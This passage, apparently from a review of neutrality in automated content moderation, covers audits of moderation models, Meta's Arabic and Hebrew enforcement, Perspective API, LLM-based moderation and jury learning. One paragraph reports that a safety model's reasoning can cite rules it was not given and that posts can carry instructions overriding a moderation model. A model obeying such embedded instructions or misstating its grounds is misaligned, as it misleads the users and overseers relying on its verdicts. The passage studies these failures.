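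Some of the disagreements that Fasching and Lelkes found would remain after this adjustment, including those over compliments of the form "All [slur] are great people". When the slur was against Black people, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored these compliments between 0.86 and 1.00, well above its average of 0.54 for attacks on "woke people". OpenAI's moderation service scored them between 0.02 and 0.14, well below its average of 0.42 for the attacks. The two systems rank the sentences in opposite orders, so no pair of thresholds can reconcile them. Claude's scores fit the view that a slur does harm in any sentence, and OpenAI's fit the view that the message as a whole matters more. People hold both views, so this looks like a difference in values, even if nobody at either company chose it deliberately.

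Systems can also disagree because they use different lists of harms. Stranisci and colleagues found fairly good agreement between Qwen3Guard and the guard model MD-Judge (kappa 0.60), but much less between either of them and Llama Guard (0.30 and 0.34). Among sentences that the simple filters had passed, 69 percent of Llama Guard's "unsafe" verdicts concerned intellectual property or privacy, while 75 percent of MD-Judge's concerned toxicity and how groups are represented. Much of this disagreement probably comes from what the developers told each model to look for. A forum with no interest in copyright could ignore those flags, and the remaining verdicts might agree better.

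Mistakes are harder to identify because calling a score wrong requires a standard. Mistral's service gave scores above 0.99 to complimentary sentences about members of the Ku Klux Klan, which Fasching and Lelkes treat as false positives. On a forum that bans praise of violent racist organisations, those scores would be correct, and the 0.03 from OpenAI's service would be the mistake.

Some disagreement may also be random, like the conflicts that Gomez and colleagues found between retrained copies of one classifier. Audits of commercial systems need a baseline for this variation before anyone attributes all conflicts between the systems to different values.

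Fasching and Lelkes also estimated where each language model switches from "not hate speech" to "hate speech", using the fact that the models gave both a score and a yes-or-no verdict. For each group they fitted a curve,

P(yes) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*a* + *b*·score)),

which reaches 50 percent at a score of −*a*/*b*. For Mistral Large this point was around 0.4 for Christians and "woke people" and 0.5 for Asians, so a score of 0.45 would usually lead to a "yes" for the first two groups and a "no" for the third. A model can therefore apply different thresholds to different groups without anyone having set them.

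The estimates are less reliable at the extremes. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's estimated threshold for the worst anti-Black slur was practically zero, but the model gave almost all sentences with that slur the maximum score. With so few low scores, the data cannot show at what score the verdict would change.

### Comparing two posts at a time

A better way to separate values from thresholds is to show a judge two posts and ask which is worse, since that question needs no threshold. Davidson's *AI reasoning effort mirrors human decision time on content moderation tasks* (2025) used this design with 1,854 American adults and three models (OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 4). Davidson created images of posts that varied in the author's identity, the topic, the slurs and swearing, and the number of people who had reacted. People and models saw the same nearly 30,000 pairs, along with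 a policy like Twitter's, and chose the post in each pair that was more likely to break the policy.

The results are among the better evidence that models can respond to moderation cases much as people do. Davidson compared how long people took with how much reasoning text the models generated before answering. When both posts contained the same slur, or neither contained one, people took 4.5 seconds longer, about 40 percent of the typical time. All three models also generated at least one standard deviation more text. Gemini, the only model whose reasoning Davidson could read, typically wrote that both posts broke the policy and then discussed details such as the author's identity and the topic, which a list of banned words can't take into account.

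The pairs that were hard for the models were not exactly the same as those that were hard for people. People were slowest when neither post was offensive or when both insulted white people, while Gemini generated the most text for two posts with the same generic insult. Davidson suggests that services could use long reasoning as a sign that a post needs human review. But he measured effort rather than choices, and a person and a model can both need more effort to compare the same two posts and still pick different ones.

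## Records of moderation systems in use

In Davidson's study, people and models compared mock posts, so their choices affected no one. On a real platform, such a choice can take down a protest movement's account or leave a threat up for its target to see. Records of systems in use are the best evidence of these consequences, and of where a company did and didn't spend money. They don't reliably show how common failures are, because journalists, campaigners and courts mostly hear about wrong decisions and seldom know how many were right. They also rarely show whether human moderators would have done better, since nobody had a team of people judge the same posts at the same time.

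### Facebook's race-blind rule

For years, Facebook's automated hate speech system did not distinguish attacks on white people from attacks on Black people, or attacks on men from attacks on women. According to The Root's *Facebook Plans to Place Greater Priority on Removing Anti-Black Hate Speech*, it treated "men are trash" as no less serious than more vicious posts about Black, Muslim or LGBTQ people.

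In 2019 Facebook researchers asked users to rank abusive posts by how harmful they were. *Facebook researchers wanted to block racist hate speech* (Canales, 2021) reports that they surveyed 10,000 users. According to Axios' *Facebook sidelined hate speech study* (2021), respondents, including white conservatives, consistently considered attacks on minorities the most harmful, but Facebook's software detected comments denigrating white people more aggressively than attacks on any other group. The researchers proposed retuning the software to find and delete the attacks that users thought worst, those on Black, Jewish, Muslim, LGBTQ and mixed-race people.

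Using internal documents obtained by The Washington Post, Dwoskin, Tiku and Kelly (2020) described an overhaul of Facebook's hate speech moderation called the WoW ("worst of the worst") Project in *Facebook will start policing anti-Black hate speech more aggressively than anti-White comments*. Facebook confirmed to Business Insider that it would stop automatically flagging or removing a small subset of attacks on white people, men and Americans, and would make its software more sensitive to attacks on minorities. A year later the Post reported that executives had rejected the researchers' full plan. The Post's sources described the changes as half-measures that left minorities more likely to encounter racist language, according to a copy of the article on the website of IBW21, a Black American advocacy organisation.

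A group-blind rule can still remove more of one group's posts than another's. Nieman Lab (2020) quotes the Post's explanation that people who describe discrimination often criticise white people, and that Facebook's software often removed what they wrote. A group-blind system would give the same verdict to the invented posts "White people always follow me round their shops" and "Black people always follow me round their shops". But if Black users write the first far more often than anyone writes the second, and the system deletes both, most of the deleted posts will be from Black users.

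Facebook's alternative was to give each type of attack a numerical severity score. Suppose users see "men are trash" 50,000 times and a slur against Black people 10,000 times. If every view counts the same, engineers who want to reduce harm should work on "men are trash". If a view of the slur counts ten times as much, the slur's total is 100,000 against 50,000, and they should work on the slur instead. The result depends on this weight, which somebody has to choose.

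A group-blind rule spares a company from ranking groups, and users can predict how the rule will apply to them. Staff in California do not have to decide which religions are vulnerable in which countries, when the majority in one may be a persecuted minority in another. But the same words can do more damage to people who already face violence or exclusion, and Facebook's users seemed to agree across political lines. Their ranking is evidence of what people consider harmful, which may differ from the harm itself. It could also reflect wording, if the posts about minorities were nastier. The survey by Solomon and colleagues avoids that problem by varying the target and the severity separately, and it found a similar pattern.

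Some of the trouble at Facebook came from uneven detection, not from group-blindness. If software catches 90 percent of forbidden posts about white people and 50 percent of forbidden posts about Black people, it is failing to apply a group-blind rule. Engineers could narrow that gap by improving detection where it is worst, without ranking any groups. Severity weights would be a further and more controversial step.

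Facebook's leaders described their position as "politically neutral", according to Axios, but Canales writes that they rejected the plan for fear of angering "conservative partners". If Canales is right, they based the decision on a value other than removing harm, so their choice of a group-blind rule was not neutral in Phillips-Brown's sense, even though the rule itself did not explicitly favour any group.

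### Arabic and Hebrew

After the fighting in Gaza between 10 and 21 May 2021, critics accused Meta, Facebook's parent company, of mishandling posts about the conflict. Meta's Oversight Board recommended an independent examination of whether the company moderated Arabic and Hebrew without bias, including through automation. Meta (2025) says that it was already planning a review, and that it chose a "rapid" one over a full human rights assessment so that work could start quickly.

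BSR (Business for Social Responsibility), a consultancy, reviewed Meta's moderation of content in Arabic and Hebrew. Between September 2021 and April 2022 it interviewed Meta's staff and people affected by the company's decisions, and analysed cases in both languages, including actions by human reviewers and by software. It concluded that Meta had made errors both in removing content and in leaving it up. According to Lawfare, BSR identified several causes, including Meta's lack of a Hebrew classifier for hostile speech when it had one for Arabic, its shortage of reviewers who knew either language, and its legal obligations concerning groups that the United States designates as terrorist.

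A hypothetical example shows the effect the missing classifier could have. If there are 10,000 comments in each language, 500 of them hostile, an Arabic classifier with 80 percent recall and a 4 percent false positive rate would correctly flag 400 hostile comments and wrongly flag 380 others.

| | Arabic, with a classifier | Hebrew, without one |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile comments removed | 400 | 0 |
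| Hostile comments left up | 100 | 500 |
| Acceptable comments wrongly removed | 380 | 0 |

People who write in Arabic suffer all the wrongful removals, and people attacked in Hebrew comments get no automated protection. The outcome would be the same even if the Arabic classifier were perfectly even-handed among Arabic comments. Meta failed here at what Patten calls neutrality of treatment, because it gave the two languages different tools.

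According to the Free Speech Project's *Report finds Facebook censored Free Speech rights of Palestinian users*, BSR found "various instances of unintentional bias" at Meta but did not find intentional bias. In one of the best-known mistakes, a worker at an outsourcing company added #AlAqsa to a list of blocked hashtags because Meta had flagged the al-Aqsa Martyrs Brigade as a terrorist organisation. This hid the hashtag from search, although al-Aqsa is also the name of one of Islam's holiest mosques. Even a carefully designed program could have made the same error.

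In its response, Meta (2022) agreed to continue its work on Hebrew classifiers and said that it had launched one for hostile speech since May 2021, but protection remained unequal. After the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, The Intercept (2023) quoted a Wall Street Journal report that Meta had acknowledged internally that it was not running the classifier on Instagram comments because it lacked enough data for the system to work properly. The Intercept also searched for a Hebrew hashtag meaning roughly "erase Gaza" and found dozens of results.

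Meta also lowered its thresholds that month. The Middle East Institute reports that the company normally required 80 percent certainty before its software removed an inflammatory Instagram comment. Meta lowered this to 40 percent for Israel, Lebanon, Syria, Egypt and the Palestinian territories, and then to 25 percent for the Palestinian territories alone. Ynetnews' *Meta struggles to police rules amid Israel-Gaza war* gives the same figures. Both accounts are second-hand and seem to rely on the Journal's reporting, so their agreement adds little evidence. An Oversight Board decision in the legal database Cyrilla is better confirmation of the change itself. It describes the lower thresholds as a temporary measure for the conflict and records that Meta had still not restored the old ones on 11 December 2023.

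Under the rule derived earlier, a threshold of 80 percent is right if a wrong removal is four times as bad as a missed violation. A threshold of 40 percent is right if a missed violation is one and a half times as bad as a wrong removal, and 25 percent if it is three times as bad. A comment that scored 30 percent would have stayed up if it came from Tel Aviv and come down if it came from Ramallah. Lowering the threshold from 40 to 25 percent removed all Palestinian comments that scored between those values. If the scores were accurate probabilities, 600 to 750 of every 1,000 such comments were acceptable.

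Ynetnews reports that a Meta spokesperson explained the lower threshold by saying that more comments from Palestinians broke the rules. Frequency alone doesn't justify accepting weaker evidence against each comment, because an accurate probability already takes the base rate into account. If hostile comments are more common in one place, more comments there will score above any given threshold. Meta could have had better reasons. Its software might have scored hostile comments in Palestinian Arabic too low, an error that a lower threshold would partly correct, or the company might have judged that a missed threat was more dangerous there than elsewhere. Either reason would need evidence, and the second is explicitly a judgement about whose safety and whose speech to put first. Some of Meta's Muslim employees objected on an internal forum that the company's actions contradicted its public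 statements.

The campaign group Human Rights Watch (2023) reviewed 1,050 cases of online censorship from more than 60 countries and accused Meta of suppressing support for Palestinians. The group acknowledged that its cases were "not necessarily a representative analysis". They show that many people lost posts, but not how common wrongful removals were, since 1,050 would be 10.5% of 10,000 removals but about 0.01% of 10 million. People who expect censorship are also more likely to notice and report it. Estimating the rate would require a random sample of Meta's decisions in both languages, which only Meta can draw.

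### Perspective API, 2017 to 2026

Outsiders could examine Google's Perspective API far more easily, because anyone with access could send it sentences and read the scores. Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, launched it in 2017 and offered it for free. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau et al., 2026) traces the service's history up to its scheduled closure on 31 December 2026. At its peak it handled 500 million requests a day, and its users included The New York Times.

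Perspective scored short texts for toxicity from 0 to 1. Jigsaw defined a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable *and* likely to make people leave a discussion, but its instructions let annotators apply the label if a comment met *either* condition. "Landlords are parasites" is rude but might draw people into the discussion on a renters' forum, so it could be toxic under the instructions but not the published definition. Hartmann and colleagues also cite an experiment in which removing toxic posts from people's feeds reduced the time they spent there, which casts doubt on whether toxicity generally drives people away.

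The score was easy to misread too. Jigsaw normalised it against a collection in which half the comments were toxic, a far higher share than most websites have. Suppose that a score of 0.8 meant an 80 percent chance of toxicity in such a collection. On a forum where 5 percent of comments are toxic, the odds change from 4 to 1 to

4 × (0.05 / 0.95) ≈ 0.21 to 1,

which is a probability of only about 17 percent. A moderator who took 0.8 at face value would think most such comments were toxic when five in six were fine.

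Jigsaw found a serious bias in its own early tests, where harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man" received high toxicity scores just for naming an identity. The company published the problem and later ran a public competition about it, which Hartmann and colleagues call rare among commercial providers. It also released datasets, guidance on thresholds and some documentation of its models. Later researchers still found that Perspective disproportionately flagged LGBTQ content and reclaimed slurs.

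Perspective also disproportionately flagged African American English. Sap and colleagues had documented the same pattern in classifiers built by academics in 2019, so the problem was not unique to Google. The annotators may be one source, since the later survey by Sap and colleagues linked ratings of the dialect to the raters' politics. But Jigsaw never documented who its annotators were or exactly how they worked. Hartmann and colleagues conclude that outsiders can measure the disparity but cannot tell whether it came from the annotators, their instructions or the texts they read. Perspective also missed a good deal of hate aimed at marginalised groups, so members of those groups could have harmless posts removed and still be exposed to abuse.

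Scores also differed between languages. Perspective gave an abusive Hindi word a score of 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97. It also rated German text as more toxic than comparable text in other languages. *Toxic Bias* (2023) points to research that had used the tool to compare toxicity between countries. Researchers making such a comparison could easily mistake a fault in the software for a trait of German users. The paper also describes tests in which well-known antisemitic codes substantially lowered a message's score.

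By then much research depended on the tool. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that used or studied it. Researchers tested it against other classifiers in 83 of them, and used it to measure online discussion in 50, to filter training data for language models in 29, and to grade the output of language models in 61. The remaining 18 were critiques of it.

Jigsaw retrained its toxicity model from time to time without numbering the versions. Some retraining was necessary because slang changes, but the same text could get a different score a year later. When researchers rescored a standard set of prompts with a later version, about 10,000 changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way, which roughly halved the number of toxic prompts. Rescoring also changed the order of 37 language models in a widely used ranking, although nobody had altered the prompts or the language models.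 Some models therefore rose in the ranking only because Jigsaw's model now defined toxicity differently, a change that Jigsaw had never announced as a new definition.

Using Perspective for several jobs made its mistakes harder to see. A developer might use it to delete toxic text from a model's training data, and so delete too much African American English. The model would then learn from fewer examples of the dialect and might write it less often. If the developer also graded the model's output with Perspective, the model would score well partly because it avoided speech that Perspective wrongly rates as toxic. Hartmann and colleagues argue this from how researchers used the tool, and have not measured the size of the effect.

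Perspective did poorly in realistic tests, but it outperformed academic hate speech classifiers. Hartmann and colleagues caution that its failures are unusually well documented because Jigsaw published so much about it, and that nobody has comparable evidence about closed competitors. Comparing companies by their known failures therefore favors those that disclose less.

The obvious replacements for Perspective share some of its weaknesses. OpenAI's moderation service is also free, but its categories are fixed, and researchers who request the latest version may get a different model from month to month. Guard models with downloadable weights stay the same once a researcher has saved a copy, but whoever writes the policy prompt defines harm. Before the closure, Hartmann and colleagues saved Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text so that others could still study it. They also asked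 Jigsaw to release the models and the annotation guidelines. Without these, nobody will be able to establish where the biases came from.

### Meta's move to language models

In March 2026 Meta announced that it would use more advanced AI to enforce its rules. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reported that the tools are built on large language models and would take over some of the work done by contractors such as Accenture. Meta (2026) reported early results in which the new systems found 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught, detected twice as much adult sexual solicitation as human reviewers while making over 60 percent fewer mistakes, and worked in languages spoken by 98 percent of people online. People would still make the most consequential decisions, including those on appeals against disabled accounts.

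Almost everyone wants fewer scams, and whether a site is impersonating a sports shop is largely a question of fact. None of the published results concerned hate speech or political argument, where people disagree about what counts as a mistake. The results are therefore good evidence that language models can outperform Meta's reviewers on some tasks, but have little bearing on neutrality. Meta also stressed that its written rules would stay the same. However, the audits found that two systems can classify the same post quite differently, so replacing the reviewer can change moderation decisions even if the policy does not change.

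In *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, the Oversight Board's co-chairs (Aswad, Carozza and colleagues) welcomed the plan. They thought it could reduce wrongful removals, improve moderation in neglected languages and spare reviewers from horrifying material, but they worried about models "effectively deciding what speech should stay" without human rights at the core of the decision. They asked Meta for regular audits and for published tests of how the models perform in different cultures and conflict zones.

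*Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported Meta's statement that AI was already doing half of its content review by June. The headline overstates the plan, since *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings* (Wallace, 2026) cites the Financial Times as reporting that Meta aims to automate at least 90 percent of reviews in some categories by the end of the year. Meta told the newspaper that its models made 13 percent fewer errors than human reviewers and caught 10 percent more violations, while some employees warned that Meta was automating too quickly and with too little oversight.

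Meta's 13 percent figure is a rare direct comparison with human reviewers, and if it is accurate, going back to them would mean more mistakes overall. But it doesn't show which users the mistakes would affect. Suppose reviewers made 1,000 errors, 100 of them on posts in Arabic, and the models made 870, 200 of them on posts in Arabic. Total errors would be 13 percent lower, but Arabic speakers would face twice as many. The figure also depends on whose verdicts Meta treated as correct when it counted the errors.

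In October 2026 several mistakes affected politics directly. On 17 October, during a day of protests across the United States, Meta suspended the Instagram account of the No Kings coalition for about 90 minutes. A Meta spokesman first blamed unusually high activity, then said the next day that security software had caused the suspension after detecting an AI tool reading profiles and posts. In Brazil, President Lula's re-election campaign complained to the electoral court that Meta was restricting its posts and favouring his opponent, Flávio Bolsonaro. Its examples included comments calling Bolsonaro a "future prisoner", which Meta's automatic translation had turned into "future president". The newspaper Folha de S. Paulo reported internal messages in which Meta staff acknowledged that the company had restricted Lula's accounts more than Bolsonaro's.

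The court ordered Meta to treat the candidates equally or pay 500,000 reais (about $98,000) a day. Meta denied favouring anyone and blamed technical errors. It told the court it had introduced 17 measures, including a human review within two hours whenever software restricted a presidential campaign's advertising account. Bolsonaro's campaign then also complained of unequal treatment. Lula won the election on 25 October, and in early November the court had not yet decided on a fine.

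Brazil's electoral prosecutors argued that the errors differed between the candidates and that this undermined Meta's explanation. The difference alone proves less than they argued, because if ten faults fell at random on two equally active campaigns, one campaign would get at least seven of them about a third of the time. The internal messages are stronger evidence of unequal effect, but they don't establish that anyone intended it. Intent may not matter much to a candidate who loses reach two weeks before a vote, but it matters a great deal for the remedy, since a company can repair a software fault but would need different people or incentives to stop deliberate favouritism.

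It is also unclear how far Meta's new language models were responsible. A security alarm and a bad translation are not judgements that a post is harmful, and the "technical errors" Meta referred to could have occurred in almost any kind of software. These incidents therefore do not prove that language models are politically biased moderators, but they do show that automated enforcement can silence one side at a critical moment.

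IANS's *Oversight Board criticises Meta over election-related moderation errors* (2026) reports that the Board criticised Meta on 20 October and thought its safeguards should have caught the No Kings mistake. The Board asked why the accounts were not in Cross-Check, a programme that gives prominent political accounts extra human review before Meta acts against them. Such a programme makes treatment less neutral, because a tenants' group with 200 followers does not get the same review. The Board also repeated a request it had made after Brazil's 2022 election, that Meta publish measures of how well its election work succeeds. Meta publishes how many accounts and advertisements it acts on, but those totals do not show how many of the actions were wrong or whom the mistakes affected.

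The Oversight Board began a wider inquiry on 1 October. *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) asks for public comments on how language models compare with older classifiers and human reviewers, when a case should go to a person, and how outsiders could audit the systems. Meta has given the Board early, confidential access to its new enforcement system, so the Board may be able to compare error rates between languages or political camps, which nobody outside the company has managed. Confidentiality could limit how much of that comparison it can publish. The Board had not released its findings by early December 2026.

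## Tests of methods for making automated judgements more neutral

While the Oversight Board works on its inquiry, companies and researchers are testing ways to make automated moderation more neutral. They have different ideas of what neutrality requires: following a written rule faithfully, choosing the judges openly, finding verdicts that opposing camps agree on, balancing the sides, or letting each reader decide. Every method still requires somebody to make a value judgement, and the main differences are who makes it and how visible it is.

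### Separating the rule from the judge

With a policy prompt, people write the rules and the software only applies them. This would make the software neutral relative to the aim of enforcing the policy, but only if its verdicts change when the policy's meaning changes and stay the same when only the wording changes.

Palla and colleagues tested how the wording of a policy affects a model's judgements, using 2,115 requests that users of a music platform had typed to create playlists. With the platform's moderators, they labelled each request as acceptable or as breaking a particular rule. They then gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, the same policy in several styles. Bullet points and sections produced the highest accuracy, and wordy descriptions the lowest. A version with altered punctuation and a more concise version were almost equally accurate, at 78.90 and 78.97 percent, but led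 to different verdicts on some requests. Random variation between runs may explain some of these differences. Still, a forum that changed only the punctuation of its policy might start deleting different posts.

This sensitivity also makes mistakes hard to trace, because a wrong decision could come from the policy's wording, the model or the two together. Palla and colleagues recommend keeping a "prompt genealogy", a record of every change to the prompt and the reason for it. They also worry that companies will simplify their policies to suit the models, and compare this to the code that made American television stations more alike in the 1950s and 1960s.

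OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) describes a test of gpt-oss-safeguard in which the model received several policies at once and was counted as correct on a piece of content only if its verdict was right under every policy. The larger version succeeded 46.3 percent of the time, compared with 32.5 percent for the same model without the specialised training and 52.2 percent for OpenAI's in-house system. These figures understate the models' accuracy on individual policies. If there were five policies and the errors were independent, a model that was right 86 percent of the time on each would be right on all five about 47 percent of the time. OpenAI does not give the number of policies or say whether the training data included them, so the test does not show how well the model follows a new policy.

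OpenAI also warns that the model's written reasoning can include language that does not reflect the policy it was given. A forum that sent this reasoning to the author of a deleted post might cite a rule it does not have. Posts can also contain instructions to the model. When OpenAI tested the models as chatbots, a use it does not recommend, the larger one resisted 73 percent of the messages that tried to override its instructions, and the smaller one 51 percent. If the models have the same weakness when moderating posts, people who know how to exploit it will be treated more leniently.

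Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025), in *CoPE*, tested unfamiliar policies more directly. CoPE is a small model from the company Zentropi, based on Google's Gemma 2. The team wrote a moderate policy for each of seven harms, including hate speech, harassment and drug sales, and four stricter or looser versions of each. For some harms they added versions that differed only in a detail, such as leaving out one protected group. They labelled the same posts under each version and trained the model on all the results. The landlord post, for example, could break a policy that protects social status and comply with one that does not, so a model that ignored the policy would get one of those verdicts wrong.

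To produce clear policies, the team had a language model reword each draft, then used a moderation tool built on GPT-4 to label posts under both wordings. People checked the posts on which the labels differed and revised the policy, until the two sets of labels matched with an F1 above 0.9. The team kept some posts and some policy versions out of training and used them for the test:

| Harm | CoPE's F1 | GPT-4o's F1 |
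|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 91% | 87% |
| Toxicity | 90% | 75% |
| Sexual content | 89% | 82% |
| Self-harm | 88% | 88% |
| Harassment | 73% | 30% |

The results are good evidence that training can make even a small model respond to the policy it is given. But the same team wrote the unseen policies, in a standard format, as variations on seven familiar harms. Chakrabarti and colleagues also left out rules that require a judgement about an author's intentions or the truth of a claim, and they needed policies that different readers would apply in the same way. The forum's rule against "hateful or threatening posts" would not have qualified. Someone would have had to rewrite it to settle the hard cases, and would have made most of the value judgements in doing so. The team tested CoPE only in English and did not check whether its mistakes affected some groups more than others.

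CoPE did less well in an outside test. Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos (2026), in *To Jev or Not?*, gave a compressed version of it, along with other models, four collections of labelled posts and a definition of hate speech for each collection. They used macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for hateful and acceptable posts:

| Collection | CoPE | GPT-6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Constructed test cases (HateCheck) | 0.94 | 0.98 |
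| Posts written to fool classifiers | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| Comments from YouTube, Reddit and Twitter | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Posts from Twitter and Gab (HateXplain) | 0.64 | 0.78 |

Even GPT-6 Sol, one of OpenAI's strong 2026 models, did much worse on real posts than on constructed ones. The labels may partly explain this, since annotators do not always follow a dataset's published definition, and for HateXplain the researchers had to use a definition from earlier work. Across all the models, supplying the definition significantly improved agreement with the labels in 29 percent of comparisons and reduced it in another 29 percent. Asking about each part of the definition separately improved agreement in 20 percent of comparisons and reduced it in about 37 percent.

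A model can also score well on several policies without distinguishing between them. Suppose one rule forbids the first and second of three posts, and another forbids the first and third. A model that forbids all three is right two times out of three under each rule, but it gets both verdicts right only for the first post. Zhang, Peng and Loftin (2026), in *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation*, tested for this problem by having four models judge the same texts under three rules, against offensive wording, hostile intention and usable instructions for causing harm. On a sample of 20,000 online comments, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 91 percent of the comments that broke the wording rule but only 25 percent of those that broke the intention rule. The models often gave the same verdict under the intention and instructions rules when the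 reference verdicts differed. However, Zhang and colleagues derived the reference verdicts from another model's scores, so some of the apparent failures may be errors in those verdicts.

Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, argue that prompts alone cannot govern a community, however well written. A forum's prompt usually ranks below the model developer's own instructions, which can override it. The model's training can also keep it from following the prompt, as with alignment inertia and the failed attempts to steer models on slurs. Communities also need to discuss edge cases, hear appeals and revise their rules as language changes, and volunteers who no longer judge posts may lose the knowledge they need to write good rules. Neumann and colleagues conclude that models should only assist human decisions, because a model cannot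 take responsibility for a verdict. Few large platforms could have a person decide every case, but the forum could at least have people decide every appeal and let those people change the policy.

### Choosing the judges openly

In jury learning, the forum openly chooses whose opinions count towards the verdict, rather than trying to keep personal opinions out of it. The original version, described in *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022), used 107,620 social media comments, each with five ratings from 0 (not toxic) to 4 (extremely toxic). The 17,280 raters had also stated their gender, race, politics and other characteristics. The team trained a model to predict how each rater would rate a new comment, much as a streaming service predicts whether a subscriber will like a film.

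The method then works in four steps:

1. The forum allocates the seats on a jury, usually 12, to people with chosen characteristics.
2. The software draws matching people at random from the dataset and predicts each one's rating of the post.
3. It averages the 12 ratings, then repeats the draw, 100 times in the study, and takes the median of the averages.
4. It compares the result with a threshold, which in the study was 1, or "slightly toxic".

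If group *k* holds *p*k of the 12 seats and its members' predicted rating is *s*k, the jury's average is

*v* = Σ *p*k*s*k / 12.

Suppose that owners would rate "Landlords are parasites" at 1.6 and tenants would rate it at 0.6. Two juries then give the same post different verdicts:

| Jury | Average rating | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 8 owners and 4 tenants | (8 × 1.6 + 4 × 0.6) / 12 = 1.27 | Toxic |
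| 4 owners and 8 tenants | (4 × 1.6 + 8 × 0.6) / 12 = 0.93 | Not toxic |

The software can also find the smallest change to a jury that would reverse its verdict. A jury of six owners and six tenants gives the post an average score of 1.1, which makes the verdict toxic, but replacing two owners with tenants reverses it. Someone whose post was deleted would learn more from this than from a score of 0.74.

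The predictions of individual ratings were off by 0.61 points on average, compared with 0.90 for a standard classifier that predicts one rating for everyone. The average error fell most for Black raters, from 1.12 to 0.65. Gordon and colleagues also asked moderators from Discord and Reddit to design juries for an imaginary platform. The 16 juries they analysed had 2.9 times the share of non-white jurors found in the original data, and on average they reversed 13.6 percent of the standard classifier's verdicts. The juries and the standard classifier used different models, though, so the change of model, rather than the choice of jurors, may explain some of the reversals.

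The method moves the value judgement into the allocation of jury seats, where people can see it and argue about it, but provides no rule for allocating them. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that someone who picks racist jurors will get a racist model. In simulations by Chen and Lee, a jury pool that matched the makeup of the population protected some groups less than others, so copying the population does not settle who should get the seats. The jurors are also only predictions of real people, and those people never read the post, hear the other side or change their minds. A company could also blame the jury for an unpopular verdict, although the company chose the jury.

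*ModelCitizens* (Suvarna, Chance and colleagues, 2025) lets the people a post is about decide whether it is toxic. The researchers collected about 40,000 ratings of 6,822 posts about eight groups, including Muslims, Black people and women. Half of the ratings for each post came from members of the group and half from outsiders. Members and outsiders disagreed on 27.5 percent of posts. Outsiders were more likely overall to call a post toxic, but for posts about Asian people they more often missed harm that members saw.

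Giving a minority more say may not always lead to more deletions. Black respondents in Chen and Lee's data were more likely than white respondents to want comments removed, but in *ModelCitizens*, raters who were not Black gave posts about Black people higher toxicity ratings than Black raters did. These results are compatible because the studies asked different questions about different material. They suggest that a forum would need to test a change of judges on its own posts to predict whether it will make moderation stricter or more lenient.

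Suvarna and colleagues then trained a classifier on the members' ratings, and it outperformed OpenAI's o4-mini by 5.5 percent on 669 test posts. But they also scored the test against members' ratings, so it shows that the classifier learned those members' standards, not that everyone should adopt them. The original posts came from a collection of computer-written text about minorities, and GPT-4o wrote the surrounding conversations.

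### Looking for agreement across a divide

Community Notes, a system on X (formerly Twitter), looks for agreement among people who usually disagree instead of allocating seats. Users write notes that add context to a post, and other users rate the notes as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X shows a note publicly only if people with different outlooks find it helpful. Meta adopted a version in the United States in 2025.

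The core of the algorithm predicts each rating, on a scale from 0 (not helpful) to 1 (helpful), as

predicted rating = *μ* + *i*u + *i*n + *f*u × *f*n.

Here *μ* is the overall mean, *i*u is how generous rater *u* tends to be, and *i*n is how helpful note *n* seems to people in general. The numbers *f*u and *f*n represent the viewpoints of the rater and the note. Their product is positive when the two are on the same side and negative when they are on opposite sides. The software fits all the numbers to the ratings together, without any labels for who is on which side, so people who tend to like the same notes get similar viewpoint numbers.

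Suppose someone posts "Rents here doubled last year", and two users write notes. Note A links to official figures showing a 9 percent rise. Note B says the poster is a paid activist. Let *μ* be 0.3, let every rater be equally generous (*i*u = 0), and let owners have a viewpoint of 1 and tenants −1.

| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Note's general helpfulness, *i*n | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Note's viewpoint, *f*n | 0.1 | 0.4 |
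| Owner's predicted rating | 0.3 + 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.9 | 0.3 + 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.8 |
| Tenant's predicted rating | 0.3 + 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.7 | 0.3 + 0.1 − 0.4 = 0.0 |

If nine raters in ten were owners, Note B would get an average rating of 0.72, and a system that used simple averages would probably show it. Community Notes uses *i*n instead. X's public documentation set the standard cut-off for showing a note at 0.40, although later versions added further models and checks. With that cut-off, X would show Note A but not Note B. The fitting process also penalises large values of *i*n more heavily than large viewpoint values, so when partisanship and quality could explain a note's popularity equally well, the model tends to attribute it to partisanship.

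Twitter reported in 2022 that survey participants who saw a note were 20 to 40 percent less likely to agree with a potentially misleading post. The surveys measured whether notes persuade people, not whether the system is fair to both sides.

The main objection is that a note can be accurate even if raters don't agree that it is helpful. If tenants disliked the official rent figures and rated Note A unhelpful, *i*n would fall and the note could disappear, even though the figures were correct. The formula also reduces each rater's outlook to a single number, which will mostly reflect the largest disagreement among the raters. If that disagreement is between left and right, a note that straight users like and gay users dislike could still pass as widely helpful. The system therefore gives some disagreements more weight than others, although no one chose them by hand.

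Community Notes decides which context to add to a post and leaves the post up. A forum could also require agreement between opposing sides for deletions, but it would have to choose a default. Suppose 80 percent of owners and 30 percent of tenants want the landlord post deleted. If deletion requires a majority on both sides, the post stays up. If keeping the post requires a majority on both sides, it is deleted, because only 20 percent of owners want to keep it. This is Raz's problem of the baseline again. Agreement between sides is more useful for ranking posts by severity, since Solomon and colleagues found that Democrats and Republicans largely agreed on the order.

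### Measuring balance

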